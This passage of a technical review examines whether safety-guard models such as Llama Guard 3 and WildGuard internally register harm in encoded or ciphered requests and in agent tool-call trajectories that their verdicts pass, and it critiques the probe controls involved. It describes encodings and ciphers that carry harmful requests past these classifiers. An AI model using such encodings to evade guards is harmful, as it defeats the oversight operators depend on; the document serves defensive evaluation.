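The sorting is meaningful only if the probe detects content. If the probe fails any of several controls on an encoding, Zhang and colleagues call that encoding unmeasured and assign none of its requests to a cell.

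### Allowing for chance and for length

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model it reads. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed this by giving every word in a vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising it. They used vectors from ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the words' real parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random tags, while a probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Because the second probe could memorise almost anything, its success on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo.

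This control does not carry over directly to guards. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that random tags suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply the idea to whole sentences, and harmfulness is a property of a whole request. The probe here is also fitted to one set of inputs and scored on another. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that when directions are used this way, a probe's capacity to memorise is no longer the main worry, and shuffling the labels is only one of the controls available. Zhang and colleagues used a series of such controls.

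To test whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers ran a permutation test. They kept the probe fixed, shuffled the labels of the encoded prompts 200 times, and recorded the best AUROC among the 64 places each time. An encoding passes if the real result beats at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Taking the best of 64 in every shuffle is essential, because the highest of 64 noisy numbers will usually be above 0.5 even if the probe detects nothing. The researchers found that shuffling the labels before fitting the probe makes the test far too easy. A logistic probe fitted to shuffled labels gives nearly constant scores, so its AUROC stays close to 0.5 and almost any real probe beats it.

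Llama Guard 3 passed this test on 17 of the 19 encodings and WildGuard on 12. From this test alone, one would conclude that both guards read most of the encodings and let the requests through.

Length is a simpler explanation for much of this. Ranking the plain requests by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654, and every encoding turns longer requests into longer strings. The length-matched version of the test shuffles labels only within groups of prompts of similar length. If the group with the longest prompts has 14 harmful prompts and 6 harmless ones, it still has 14 and 6 after every shuffle, so the link between length and harm remains. A probe that detects only length therefore does about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, and fails the test. With ten length groups, 6 encodings passed on Llama Guard 3 and 7 on WildGuard.

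A stricter test will pass fewer encodings whether or not it rejects the right ones. As an independent check, Zhang and colleagues tested which of the 19 encodings each guard's base model could read. Llama Guard 3's base model could read 7, and WildGuard's could read 5. If the guards can read no more encodings than their base models, at least 10 of the 17 encodings that first passed on Llama Guard 3 are false positives, as are at least 7 of the 12 on WildGuard. The table shows how many encodings passed as the researchers added each control to the probe.

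| Control | Llama Guard 3: passed | Llama Guard 3: unreadable by base model | WildGuard: passed | WildGuard: unreadable by base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 17 | at least 10 | 12 | at least 7 |
| Length-matched test | 6 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Control floor | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Held-out prompts | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

### The control floor and the finding it removed

The most striking result in the first analysis was that Llama Guard 3 blocked none of the 100 harmful requests written in one cipher, although the probe found harm in 77 of them. The guard appeared to understand the requests but did not block them, and Zhang and colleagues initially built the study around this result. The cipher also passed the length-matched test as clearly as 200 shuffles allow, since no shuffled result reached the real one. But the base model had not managed to write out a single request in that cipher.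 WildGuard had three cases of the same kind, in which 76, 69 and 66 requests per 100 were apparently readable but passed.

A small but consistent bias in the probe's scores can be statistically significant and still have nothing to do with content, so an encoding counts as measured only if the probe's AUROC on it exceeds a control floor. The controls are the encodings that a guard's base model can't read at all, twelve for Llama Guard 3 and fourteen for WildGuard. The probe's AUROC on them must come from something other than recovered content. The floor is the controls' average AUROC plus two standard deviations. Four encodings on each guard exceeded it. The probe's AUROC on the cipher that produced the 77 was only a few thousandths above the level of its controls.

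Such errors collect in the very cell that researchers most want to report. The share of requests in it is roughly

readable but passed ≈ share readable × (1 − share blocked)

If the probe wrongly finds harm in 60% of requests and the guard blocks 90%, about 6 in 100 requests will be flagged by the probe but not blocked. If the guard blocks nothing, the same faulty probe raises that figure to 60 in 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a high readable share with a block rate of exactly zero as the sign of a false positive. They treat any such figure obtained without a control, including those in their own first analysis, as an upper bound.

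The floor has its own weaknesses. The zeros in the table's third row are partly circular, because the unreadable encodings define the floor and so can't count as clearing it. The multiplier of two is also a choice. For Llama Guard 3, any value between 2.11 and 3.44 would have produced the same results without special rules. At 2.0, one control scores above the floor and is excluded only because it is a control. The encodings that pass do so by small margins.

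### Asking the base model instead

The controls depend on knowing which encodings a guard can't read. Because the guard answers only in a fixed format, Zhang and colleagues couldn't ask it to decode the requests, so they asked a stand-in model instead. They gave it each encoded request, asked for only the plain text, and allowed 256 tokens for the reply. They counted a reply as a success if it matched or contained the original, or if it was close enough in both its characters and its content words. Their first rule required an exact match and scored genuine successes as failures. They used an encoding as a control only if the stand-in's success rate was exactly zero.

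They refer to the stand-ins as the guards' base models, but the models they questioned, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, had extra training to follow instructions. According to Meta, Llama Guard 3 comes from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B. Rao and colleagues trained WildGuard from Mistral-7b-v0.3, and AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard* likewise names the version without "Instruct". Each stand-in therefore shares a base model with its guard but is not that base model. The substitution is understandable, because a pretrained model continues text and may not obey a request to decode it. Putting a few solved examples before the test item usually gets around this problem, and would allow the guards' actual base models to be tested.

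If a sibling model standing in for the guard can't decode an encoding, the guard probably can't fully read it either, because some of the differences between their tasks favour the sibling. The sibling can work out an encoded request a few letters at a time, using the letters it has already written to help with the next ones. The guard has to recover what it can before the verdict position.

Writing the request out is also harder because the stand-in has to reproduce the wording more or less correctly, whereas a probe might need only a vague trace of the topic. A guard could detect that a string is about weapons without being able to transcribe any of it. An instruction-tuned model may also refuse to write out a harmful request that it has read correctly, and a rule that scores only the text would count the refusal as a failure to read. Harmless requests in the same encoding are a cleaner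 test because the model has less reason to refuse them.

Fine-tuning could also have given a guard abilities that related models lack. There is no sign of this for Llama Guard 3. Meta's account of its training data covers conversations in several languages, search results and attacks on code interpreters, but doesn't mention encoded prompts. WildGuard's training set contains more than 31,000 adversarial prompts, both harmful and harmless, which Rao and colleagues made by rewriting plain prompts with two to seven jailbreak tactics taken from real conversations. If some of those tactics involved encodings, WildGuard may have learned to recognise them.

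If a guard can read more than its stand-in, some of the controls contain recovered content, and the floor is probably too high. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a floor that is too high can only remove encodings from the results, so some encodings may have been wrongly rejected, but this error doesn't affect the ones that survived. The count of false positives and the judgment that the 77 was an artefact both depend on the stand-ins, although the 77's closeness to the other controls supports that judgment. Scoring candidate translations under the guard's own weights would test more directly whether the guard can read more than its stand-in.

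The opposite error is also possible. If a stand-in can read an encoding that the guard can't, that encoding is dropped from the controls. This is unlikely to matter for the surviving surface encodings, because the guards' own verdicts separate harmful from harmless requests in them by around 50 points.

### Prompts the probe had already seen

Testing the probe on encodings it wasn't fitted on still leaves a gap, because the encoded requests are versions of the same 200 requests it was fitted on. A probe with this many weights can fit each training prompt individually. If the guard's vector for the encoded version of request 17 resembles its vector for the plain version, the probe will score it correctly because request 17 was labeled "harmful" in the training data, whether or not harm in general is readable from the guard's vectors.

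Zhang and colleagues closed this gap by fitting the probe to half of the plain requests and testing it on the encoded versions of the other half. They averaged the results over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC in the study fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

A comparison with the result on plain text would have revealed the problem earlier. At the same place in Llama Guard 3, a probe tested on plain requests it hadn't seen scores 0.935. The original score on encoded text was higher, at 0.985, which makes no sense if the probe was detecting only harm. The corrected score of 0.845 is 0.09 below the plain-text score, a believable drop for encoded requests.

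Fitting a probe to half as many prompts could lower its AUROC even without any memorisation. To separate the two effects, the researchers also scored each probe on encoded versions of the requests it had been fitted to. On seven combinations of guard and surface encoding, AUROC was between 0.147 and 0.238 higher for these requests than for requests not used in fitting. On the control encodings, the difference was never above 0.048. Memorisation of individual prompts therefore explains the fall. The control floor could not have revealed it, because the floor comes from encodings whose vectors don't resemble those of the plain requests, so memorising the plain requests doesn't help the probe there.

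The memorisation suggests that the guard recovered some content. A probe can recognise an encoded request only if the guard gives that request a vector similar to the one for its plain version. Length alone can't explain this, because the unreadable ciphers also preserve differences in length and show almost no such effect. The similarity could still come from surviving letters and word fragments, without the guard understanding the request. A simple test would be to check how often the plain-text vector nearest to each encoded request's vector belongs to the same request, then repeat the check with paraphrases in place of the plain versions.

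One surface encoding on Llama Guard 3 failed at this stage, with an AUROC of 0.706 against a floor of 0.707. The 0.001 shortfall alone would be a poor reason to reject it, but the result also varied between 0.63 and 0.79 across splits and was lower than the result for the cipher behind the 77. On WildGuard, a surface encoding cleared the floor by only 0.004, and Zhang and colleagues are just as cautious about it, reporting that it passes without calling it established.

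### The sentence around the encoded text

These controls all concern the probe, but the guard's verdict also has a confound. An encoded prompt differs from a plain one in its characters, but it also includes a sentence announcing the encoding, and a guard might flag that sentence.

The remedy is to vary the two separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did something similar for probes meant to detect whether a language model registers that it is being tested. Devbunova varied the format of the prompts separately from their purpose and found that the probes mostly tracked format. Zhang and colleagues put plain requests after the sentence naming each encoding and measured how many harmless ones the guard blocked. They keep an encoding in the results only if the guard blocks a larger share of the encoded harmful requests than of these harmless plain ones.

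WildGuard failed this test on the surface encoding that had barely exceeded the floor. It blocked 25 of 100 encoded harmful requests, but 44 of 100 harmless plain requests after the same sentence. Before this test, that encoding had given the largest remaining result, with 56 of every 100 requests apparently readable but still passed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the 56 can't be interpreted as an enforcement failure.

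They are right to drop it, but the probe's margin of only 0.004 over the floor is a better reason than the wrapper test. If the probe is barely distinguishable from one that detects no content, the 56 is weak evidence regardless of how the wrapper sentence affected the guard. A guard that overreacts to that sentence blocks too much, which would shrink the readable-but-passed cell. WildGuard also blocked only about 5 of 100 harmless requests in the same encoding, so its verdicts did distinguish the two groups to some degree.

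The sentence had a smaller effect elsewhere. In plain text, Llama Guard 3's block rate was 75 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Adding the sentence reduced this gap to between 63 and 70 points, depending on which encoding it named. Across the two guards, six combinations of guard and encoding passed every control, and in five of them the sentence's effect on the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

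### What survives

On each guard, three encodings pass all the controls. One changes the order but leaves the words intact, so it hardly needs decoding, and Zhang and colleagues report it only as a check. The other two are surface encodings from the same family. For one of them, the number of harmful requests that were readable but let through varied between splits over a range that includes zero. That leaves one surface encoding, whose results are the study's main finding. Zhang and colleagues do not report the last row of the table, which is calculated from their figures.

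| Per 100 requests, except AUROC | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 83 | 71 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 29 | 23 |
| Probe AUROC on held-out requests | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Control floor | 0.707 | 0.661 |
| Harmful requests readable but passed (spread across splits) | 8.1 (2 to 16) | 6.8 (2 to 14) |
| Number expected if the probe scored the passed requests like harmless ones | 4.3 | 7.3 |

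Without the held-out prompts, the guards passed 17 and 23 requests in which the probe had found harm. For Llama Guard 3, these were all the requests it let through.

The spread covers 95% of the 200 splits. It isn't a confidence interval, and it doesn't show how the result would vary with a different set of requests. Zhang and colleagues note that the spreads exclude zero, and they treat the averages as lower bounds because a probe that can't rely on memory will miss some harm.

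The threshold lets a quarter of harmless requests count as readable harm, so a quarter of the harmful requests each guard passed would count too, even if the probe could not tell them from harmless ones. That is about 4 of the 17 that Llama Guard 3 passed and about 7 of the 29 that WildGuard passed. WildGuard's 6.8 matches the expected number. Llama Guard 3's 8.1 is nearly twice the expected number, but the spread from 2 to 16 includes 4. Llama Guard 3 may therefore have an enforcement failure, but there is no good evidence of one in WildGuard.

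On the other hand, when Zhang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds, the cells shrank but none emptied, so not every request in them had scored just over the original threshold. However, they ran the held-out version only at the 75% threshold. Repeating it at a threshold that admits 5% of harmless requests would help settle the question, though with so few passed requests it would also require a larger collection.

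The probe also does no better than the verdict at telling the two groups apart. A bare label has an AUROC too, if pairs with the same label count as half right:

AUROC of the labels = (1 + share of harmful blocked − share of harmless blocked) / 2

For Llama Guard 3 this is (1 + 0.83 − 0.29) / 2 = 0.77, and for WildGuard it is 0.74. The probe's figures are 0.767 and 0.772. The finer-grained verdict score would probably do better than the labels. If the guards had recovered much more about these requests than they acted on, the probe should score much higher than the labels. Instead, it looks like a second classifier of similar quality, and two imperfect classifiers will disagree about some requests even when neither has information the other lacks. A probe fitted to 100 prompts is crude, so a better one might change this result.

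In plain text, Llama Guard 3 blocked about 98 of the 100 harmful requests and WildGuard about 99, so the encoding got requests past them. In the surviving conditions, the probe detected harm in 63 to 79 of every 100 harmful requests, but in only about 8 of the 17 that Llama Guard 3 let through and 7 of the 29 that WildGuard let through. The requests that passed tended to be those in which harm was hardest to read. That pattern fits a partial failure to read the requests at least as well as a failure to act.

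### Blocked without being readable

A guard could also block an encoded request without reading it, because encoded text looks suspicious. Zhang and colleagues find little sign of this. In the six surviving combinations of guard and encoding, at most 1 request per 100 was blocked without being readable. Only two of all 38 combinations exceed that rate, at 8 and 5 per 100, and the encoding is unmeasured in both.

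This result is weaker than it sounds. For this cell alone, they counted a request as readable if it scored above the median harmless request, as half of all harmless requests do. They chose this lenient threshold because a strict one would automatically push requests into the cell. But they acknowledge that a lenient threshold also makes an empty cell easy to obtain, and the probe they used for this cell had been trained on these same requests. At the 75% threshold, switching to held-out requests raised the count from at most 4 per 100 to between 7 and 26. They have not measured the effect of that switch at the lenient threshold.

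The guards' verdicts on harmless requests are better evidence against a simple format detector. If a guard reacted only to the look of an encoding, it would block harmless and harmful requests equally often. In the six surviving combinations, the guards blocked 36 to 54 more harmful requests per 100 than harmless ones. Differences in length could account for part of that gap but not all. The remainder is smallest for the change of order on WildGuard, at 10 points.

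### Unmeasured is not unread

On the twelve ciphers, neither guard blocked more than 2 harmful requests per 100. The guards probably couldn't read most of the ciphers, since the stand-ins couldn't either. But the experiment doesn't show this, because the probe did not pass its controls on any cipher, so its results give no information about whether the guards could read the requests. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not count the ciphers as reading failures.

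In their results for Llama Guard 3, two surface encodings are unmeasured because neither passed the controls, but treating them as unread would almost certainly be a mistake. The guard blocked 85 of the harmful requests and 53 of the harmless ones on one encoding, and 79 and 42 on the other. Those gaps are 32 and 37 points, while length could explain at most 22 points in the conditions that did pass the controls for this guard. Some of the content must therefore have reached the verdict, even though the probe could not establish that it was present in the guard's internal states.

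The method can miss harmful content that the guard does represent. The probe detects harm only if it appears along the same direction as in plain text, at one position, and strongly enough to exceed a floor. A guard could represent an encoded request's content along a different direction and still use it. A probe fitted to encoded text would find that direction, but it would also pick up every accidental difference between the harmful and harmless requests. The design avoids this problem by accepting lower sensitivity.

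### Readable but not shown to be used

Even when the probe passes, the result is only a correlation, a limit that Belinkov describes for probes in general. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors, so information can be present in a model simply because the input contained it.

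Zhang and colleagues therefore use "policy failure" only as a name for the cell. They propose next to remove the probe's direction and see whether the verdict changes. Doing this for the requests that got through would reveal little, because their verdict is already "safe". It is more informative to start with requests in the same encoding that the guard blocked. If removing the direction changes those verdicts to "safe", and removing a random direction of the same size doesn't, then the verdict normally depends on the probe's direction. The evaluator can then compare how strongly that direction is present in the two groups. If it is weaker in the requests that got through, the guard probably read them less well. If it is just as strong, something later in the computation kept it from changing the label, and only then would "enforcement failure" be the right name.

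## Tool calls by agents: unsafe use visible inside the guard but not in its verdict

On encoded requests, the probe separated harmful from harmless only slightly better than the verdict did. Jiao and Anderson found a much wider gap between probe and verdict in guards that check AI agents. An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "make payment". Each tool has a schema, a short text describing what it does and what inputs (parameters) it takes. The guard labels a trajectory, which contains the schemas, messages, calls and results.

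Jiao and Anderson call a trajectory harmful content when a request or an action is harmful by itself, and unsafe tool use when no single message looks harmful but an action is unsafe given what came before it. In their example of unsafe tool use, a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice and authorises only a review, but the agent pays the invoice, sending the right amount to the right vendor.

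### Pairs of matched trajectories

Most unsafe trajectories differ from safe ones in several ways, so a readout that separates the two could be using any of these differences. Jiao and Anderson compared matched pairs to isolate one difference at a time.

Jiao and Anderson took their tool-use pairs from the benchmark in *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a program to make twelve kinds of edits to successful agent trajectories. Four kinds change only a tool's schema, and Jiao and Anderson used the two that only remove information. MissingTypeHint deletes a parameter's type (text or number, say) and default value. AmbiguousArg either strips units or formats from the parameter descriptions, or deletes the descriptions and shortens the parameter names. There are 90 pairs for each of these two edits, and the messages and final action are byte-for-byte identical within each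 pair.

In one AmbiguousArg pair, the agent logs in to Twitter with a username and password that the user supplied. The safe member's schema calls the two parameters "username" and "password" and describes both, while the unsafe member's schema calls them "u" and "p" and describes neither. The eight messages, the other 31 schemas and the login call are the same in both.

The 258 harmful-content pairs come from HAICOSYSTEM, a collection of simulated conversations in which an evaluator grades the agent on five kinds of risk. The two conversations in a pair have the same scenario, tools and user, but the agent behaves differently. In one pair, a user asks how to modify a commercial drone for aggressive use, and the agent declines in one conversation and explains how in the other. These pairs match closely in length (median ratio 1.01) but much less closely in wording.

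### Rank accuracy

To score a guard on these pairs, Jiao and Anderson use rank accuracy, the share of pairs in which the unsafe member gets the higher score:

rank accuracy = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Chance is 0.5. Here are four invented pairs with their verdict scores:

| Pair | Unsafe member | Safe member | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −3.1 | 1 |
| B | −4.0 | −3.5 | 0 |
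| C | −1.2 | −1.2 | ½ |
| D | −5.0 | −5.6 | 1 |

The rank accuracy is 2.5 / 4 = 0.625, although the guard would label all eight trajectories safe because every score is below zero. AUROC, which compares each unsafe trajectory with all four safe ones, is 0.53. Rank accuracy is higher because it compares each trajectory only with its partner, which cancels the differences between scenarios.

Rank accuracy compares each unsafe trajectory only with its safe partner, so it is a sensitive test of whether an edit leaves any trace but a poor guide to whether a guard could act on that trace. A deployed guard receives one trajectory, without its partner. If every unsafe trajectory scored 0.1 above its partner while scores varied from −6 to −1 between scenarios, rank accuracy would be perfect, yet no threshold would separate safe from unsafe.

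### The verdict and the middle layers

Jiao and Anderson tested Qwen3Guard-4B, Llama Guard 3 and AgentDoG-4B. AgentDoG-4B's developers trained it on whole agent trajectories, using a taxonomy of where a risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm results (*AgentDoG*, 2026).

On the harmful-content pairs, the verdict scores of all three guards had a rank accuracy above 0.7. On the tool-use pairs, all three were at chance or below it. (With 180 pairs, a score with no information would land between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of cases.)

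They then computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer from the residual stream at the last token. They estimated it from four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating the held-out fifth until they had tested every pair. On tool use, this direction reached a rank accuracy of 0.94 inside the guards. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the last layer.

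These pairs show more clearly than the encoded requests did whether the verdict used the information. Only the schema differs within a pair, so a verdict score at chance means the edit did not consistently push the score towards "unsafe". The verdict did not use whatever the direction detects in the middle layers to rank these pairs correctly.

The paper's formula takes the label logits at the last token of the input, but Llama Guard 3's verdict comes two line breaks later. Jiao and Anderson do not say whether they added the line breaks before reading the logits, and they do not report the labels' combined probability. The scores above 0.7 on harmful content suggest that the logits were still informative, though perhaps less so than at the verdict position.

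A direction might also react to any damaged schema, relevant or not. As a control, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never calls, choosing one with a schema of similar length in a similar place in the list. They give figures for the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B at its best layer:

| Comparison | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|
| Edit to the called tool, against no edit | 0.981 |
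| Edit to an uncalled tool, against no edit | 0.544 |
| Edit to the called tool, against edit to an uncalled tool | 0.956 |

The direction therefore depends on whether the damaged schema belongs to the tool in use.

### Did the guard judge the call unsafe?

The guards may have inherited from their base models a representation of the tool being called, including how well its schema documents it, without any training that tied this representation to the label. This explanation fits the evidence better than Jiao and Anderson's description of unsafe tool use as "weakened at the output", which suggests that the guards formed a judgment that was lost before it reached the verdict.

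The same kind of direction reaches 0.98 in the general-purpose models from which these guards were trained, higher than in any of the guards. Guard training therefore can't have created the information, and may have slightly reduced it.

The comparison is also biased towards the direction over the verdict. Jiao and Anderson fitted the direction on about 144 labelled pairs containing the same two kinds of edit as the test pairs, while the released guards had no such examples. One fairer comparison would be to fine-tune the guard on those pairs and test its verdict on the rest.

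It is also doubtful that the direction represents safety at all. In both members of the Twitter pair, the agent puts the username and password in the right places. Nobody re-ran the trajectories after the edit, so the "unsafe" label marks a hazard from the missing documentation, not a failure that occurred. The direction could instead represent a poor description of the called tool. The control doesn't rule this out, because it changes which tool has the poor description. A better test would be to make a harmless edit to the called tool's schema, such as rewording a description without losing information, and check whether the direction still separates the pair.

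The guards may not have been wrong under their own policies. None of the 14 hazard categories that Meta lists for Llama Guard 3 covers missing documentation. The privacy category could cover the password, but both members of the pair contain it.

Results from Chen and colleagues help separate what a model represents from what its labels mean. They tested Llama Guard 3 and plain Qwen3-4B on TraceSafe, with and without the benchmark's own definitions of risk. They also had Qwen3-4B choose among five classes: benign, prompt injection, privacy leakage, hallucination (where TraceSafe puts both schema edits) and interface inconsistency.

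| Model and task | AmbiguousArg flagged, % | MissingTypeHint flagged, % | Benign flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, no definitions | 2.3 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, with definitions | 2.3 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, safe or unsafe, no definitions | 87.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, safe or unsafe, with definitions | 89.9 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, five classes with definitions | 88.4 | 85.0 | 17.3 |

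In the last row, an edited trajectory counts only if Qwen3-4B put it in the correct class. With two labels, the model called nearly everything unsafe, even when it had the definitions. With five, it found most of the edited trajectories and cleared most of the benign ones. Its output can therefore express the distinction without a probe when the question is specific enough. Part of the difference may come from a badly placed threshold in the two-label task, since the verdict score could still rank edited trajectories as less safe than benign ones even when nearly all of them get the same label.

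Llama Guard 3 adapts less to definitions in its prompt. Without them, it flagged every trajectory in which the agent sent a user's personal information to a tool that didn't need it, a hazard close to Meta's privacy category. Adding the definitions raised its detection of leaked credentials from 35% to 82% but made almost no difference for schema edits. The guard still labeled those trajectories safe when the prompt named the hazard, so a mismatch between policies can't be the whole explanation. Its training seems to have left its label unresponsive to this part of the policy.

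The gap is still a problem for operators, because none of the three labels protects them from badly documented tools. Even the verdict of AgentDoG, which was built for agent trajectories, failed on the tool-use pairs. But the pairs do not show that a guard detected danger and left it out of its verdict.

### Two nearly orthogonal directions

Jiao and Anderson compared the internal directions for tool-use harm and harmful content in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. The similarity stayed near zero through most layers in both models. If the two forms of harm had shared one direction, a better reading of it might have caught both.

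Two noisy estimates of the same direction could also look unrelated. To check this, Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each form of harm into halves, computed a direction from each half and compared the two. The similarity reached 0.81 in Qwen3-4B and 0.87 in Llama-3.1-8B, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the near-zero result. In the guards, each direction also ranked pairs for the other form of harm less accurately than pairs for its own.

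This result is narrower than the names of the directions suggest. Unrelated directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions are almost always close to right angles, with a typical similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. It would have been surprising if the direction for missing parameter descriptions had matched the one for advice on weaponising a drone. The pairs don't include unauthorised payments or injected instructions, which Jiao and Anderson also class as unsafe tool use, so the result is little evidence about either.

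The two sets of pairs also come from different benchmarks. To remove that difference, Jiao and Anderson used ATBench, a benchmark of agent trajectories introduced with AgentDoG. It has 250 trajectories in which the danger arrives through a tool, 69 with harmful content and 503 safe ones. They removed the direction that separates all unsafe trajectories from safe ones, then fitted a readout for each form of harm. The readouts had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own form and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

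The removal step could produce the low figures by itself, so they are weaker evidence of separation than they look. In an invented example, each trajectory has two numbers and the two unsafe groups are equal in size. The average tool-use trajectory lies (3, 1) away from the average safe one, and the average harmful-content trajectory lies (1, 3) away, so the two directions are fairly similar, with a cosine of 0.6. The average over all unsafe trajectories lies (2, 2) away. Removing that direction leaves (1, −1) for tool use and (−1, 1) for harmful content, which are exact opposites. A readout fitted to either group will then tend to score the other below the safe trajectories, which gives an AUROC under 0.5.

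The same happens with groups of unequal size, as long as the removed direction is a difference of means, as it is in the rest of the analysis. The figures of 0.75 to 0.78 are more informative because they show that the two kinds of unsafe trajectory still differ from each other within a single benchmark. They don't show that the original directions were nearly at right angles to each other.

### TACIT

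Jiao and Anderson used these findings to build TACIT, a guard that reads a general-purpose model's hidden states and writes no label. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had applied this approach to harmful prompts and responses, and TACIT extends it to trajectories. The underlying model stays frozen, so training changes only the readout.

The simplest version is a linear probe at one layer. On Qwen3-4B, it combines the last token's vector with the average over all tokens and has 5,121 trainable parameters. An ensemble version averages several probes. A multi-layer version selects the most useful dimensions from many layers, feeds them to another classifier and averages several such classifiers.

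The tests cover six benchmarks with 9,487 trajectories, of which Jiao and Anderson kept 1,900 for the final test. They report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes, so a guard that labels everything safe can't do well. In a second test, they trained TACIT on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each benchmark.

| Mean macro-F1, % | Trained on all six benchmarks | Tested on a benchmark left out of training |
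|---|---|---|
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B: probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B: ensemble | 85.4 | 63.3 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B: multi-layer | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT on Llama-3.1-8B: probe | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT on Llama-3.1-8B: ensemble | 85.1 | 62.2 |
| TACIT on Llama-3.1-8B: multi-layer | 85.4 | 63.5 |
| AgentDoG-4B, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, as released | 38.4 | 40.8 |

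The first column shows a lead of 18 to 24 points over the best guard, but TACIT had trained on other trajectories from the same benchmarks, while the guards ran as released. Some of the lead came from the guards' default thresholds. When Jiao and Anderson chose a threshold for each guard using each benchmark's training data, AgentDoG rose to 65.5, Llama Guard 3 to 60.9 and Qwen3Guard to 54.4, though the plain probe was still 15 points ahead.

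Most of that lead disappears on unfamiliar benchmarks. The best version of TACIT beats AgentDoG by 4.6 points and the plain Qwen3-4B probe beats AgentDoG by 1.5, but the plain Llama probe is 2.8 points behind AgentDoG. The guards' scores barely change between the columns, so the left-out tests are not simply harder. TACIT evidently learned much that was specific to each benchmark, such as its labelling policy or trajectory style.

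TraceSafe, the source of the tool-use pairs, shows this most clearly. The probe on Qwen3-4B scored 77.5 on it after training on all six benchmarks, but 41.7 when TraceSafe was left out. The multi-layer version fell from 86.5 to 48.3. Random guessing would score about 50. A misplaced threshold could explain some of the drop. Even so, training on unsafe tool use from the other five benchmarks did not produce a working detector for TraceSafe, and the direction that ranked nearly all the TraceSafe pairs correctly had been trained on pairs from that benchmark.

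AgentDoG is the best of the three guards compared, but it may not be the best available, because the comparison left out two others. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a newer version with a second training stage that uses reinforcement learning. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes TS-Guard, which judges each tool call and can write a short analysis before its label.

Jiao and Anderson also left out general-purpose models that answer a prompt, because the results would depend on the prompt. That is a fair reason, but the comparison then lacks a strong competitor. In the five-class test by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on risky and benign trajectories) of 81.3% without training on TraceSafe. The measures and test sets differ, so this score can't be compared directly with TACIT's, and Qwen3-4B's prompt contained TraceSafe's own definitions. Still,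 asking the model a well-chosen question may work about as well as reading its hidden states.

### Fine-tuning on the same data

To compare a readout with a trained guard on equal terms, Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned all the weights of both general-purpose models on TACIT's training trajectories. The fine-tuned models had to answer with the single word "safe" or "unsafe".

| Macro-F1, % | Qwen3-4B, all six | Llama-3.1-8B, all six | Qwen3-4B, TraceSafe | Llama-3.1-8B, TraceSafe |
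|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model's own label | 84.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 95.0 |
| Probe on the frozen model | 80.7 | 81.6 | 77.5 | 79.7 |
| Multi-layer readout of the frozen model | 86.2 | 85.4 | 86.5 | 89.6 |
| Multi-layer readout of the fine-tuned model | 86.5 | 87.0 | 92.6 | 95.1 |

With equal data, the written label does better than the plain probe, and the multi-layer readout roughly matches it. The multi-layer readout benefited from a search over many configurations, while the fine-tuning used a single recipe with one learning rate. The readout's practical advantage is shorter training time, at 0.36 hours for the probe compared with 2.11 hours for fine-tuning.

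The TraceSafe columns also give indirect support to the view that the released guards failed because of their training data. A model fine-tuned on data that included TraceSafe's hazards could detect them with a one-word label, and on this benchmark that label scored higher than both readouts of the frozen model. The support is indirect because the scores cover all twelve kinds of edit, and Jiao and Anderson do not report the two schema-only kinds separately.

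### Layers and speed

Jiao and Anderson fitted a probe at each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers. Macro-F1 on validation data peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 and fell to 79.0 at the last layer. They cite this pattern as a further reason to avoid the written label, since a guard writes it from the last layer. But the drop is small, and a trained probe can still find nearly all the useful information at the last layer, so depth explains little of the gap between TACIT and the released guards. When restricted to the first 22 layers, the multi-layer readout scored 85.3 instead of 86.2, and dropping the later layers should reduce the computation needed to run the model by about 39%.

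TACIT took 40 milliseconds per trajectory, AgentDoG 53 and Qwen3Guard 215. Qwen3Guard spends most of its time writing three lines of output, an average of 13.2 tokens. An operator who needs only the safety label could read the label's probability directly and skip most of that delay, so the comparison with AgentDoG, which writes two tokens, is a better measure of how much time a readout saves.

### Scores along a trajectory

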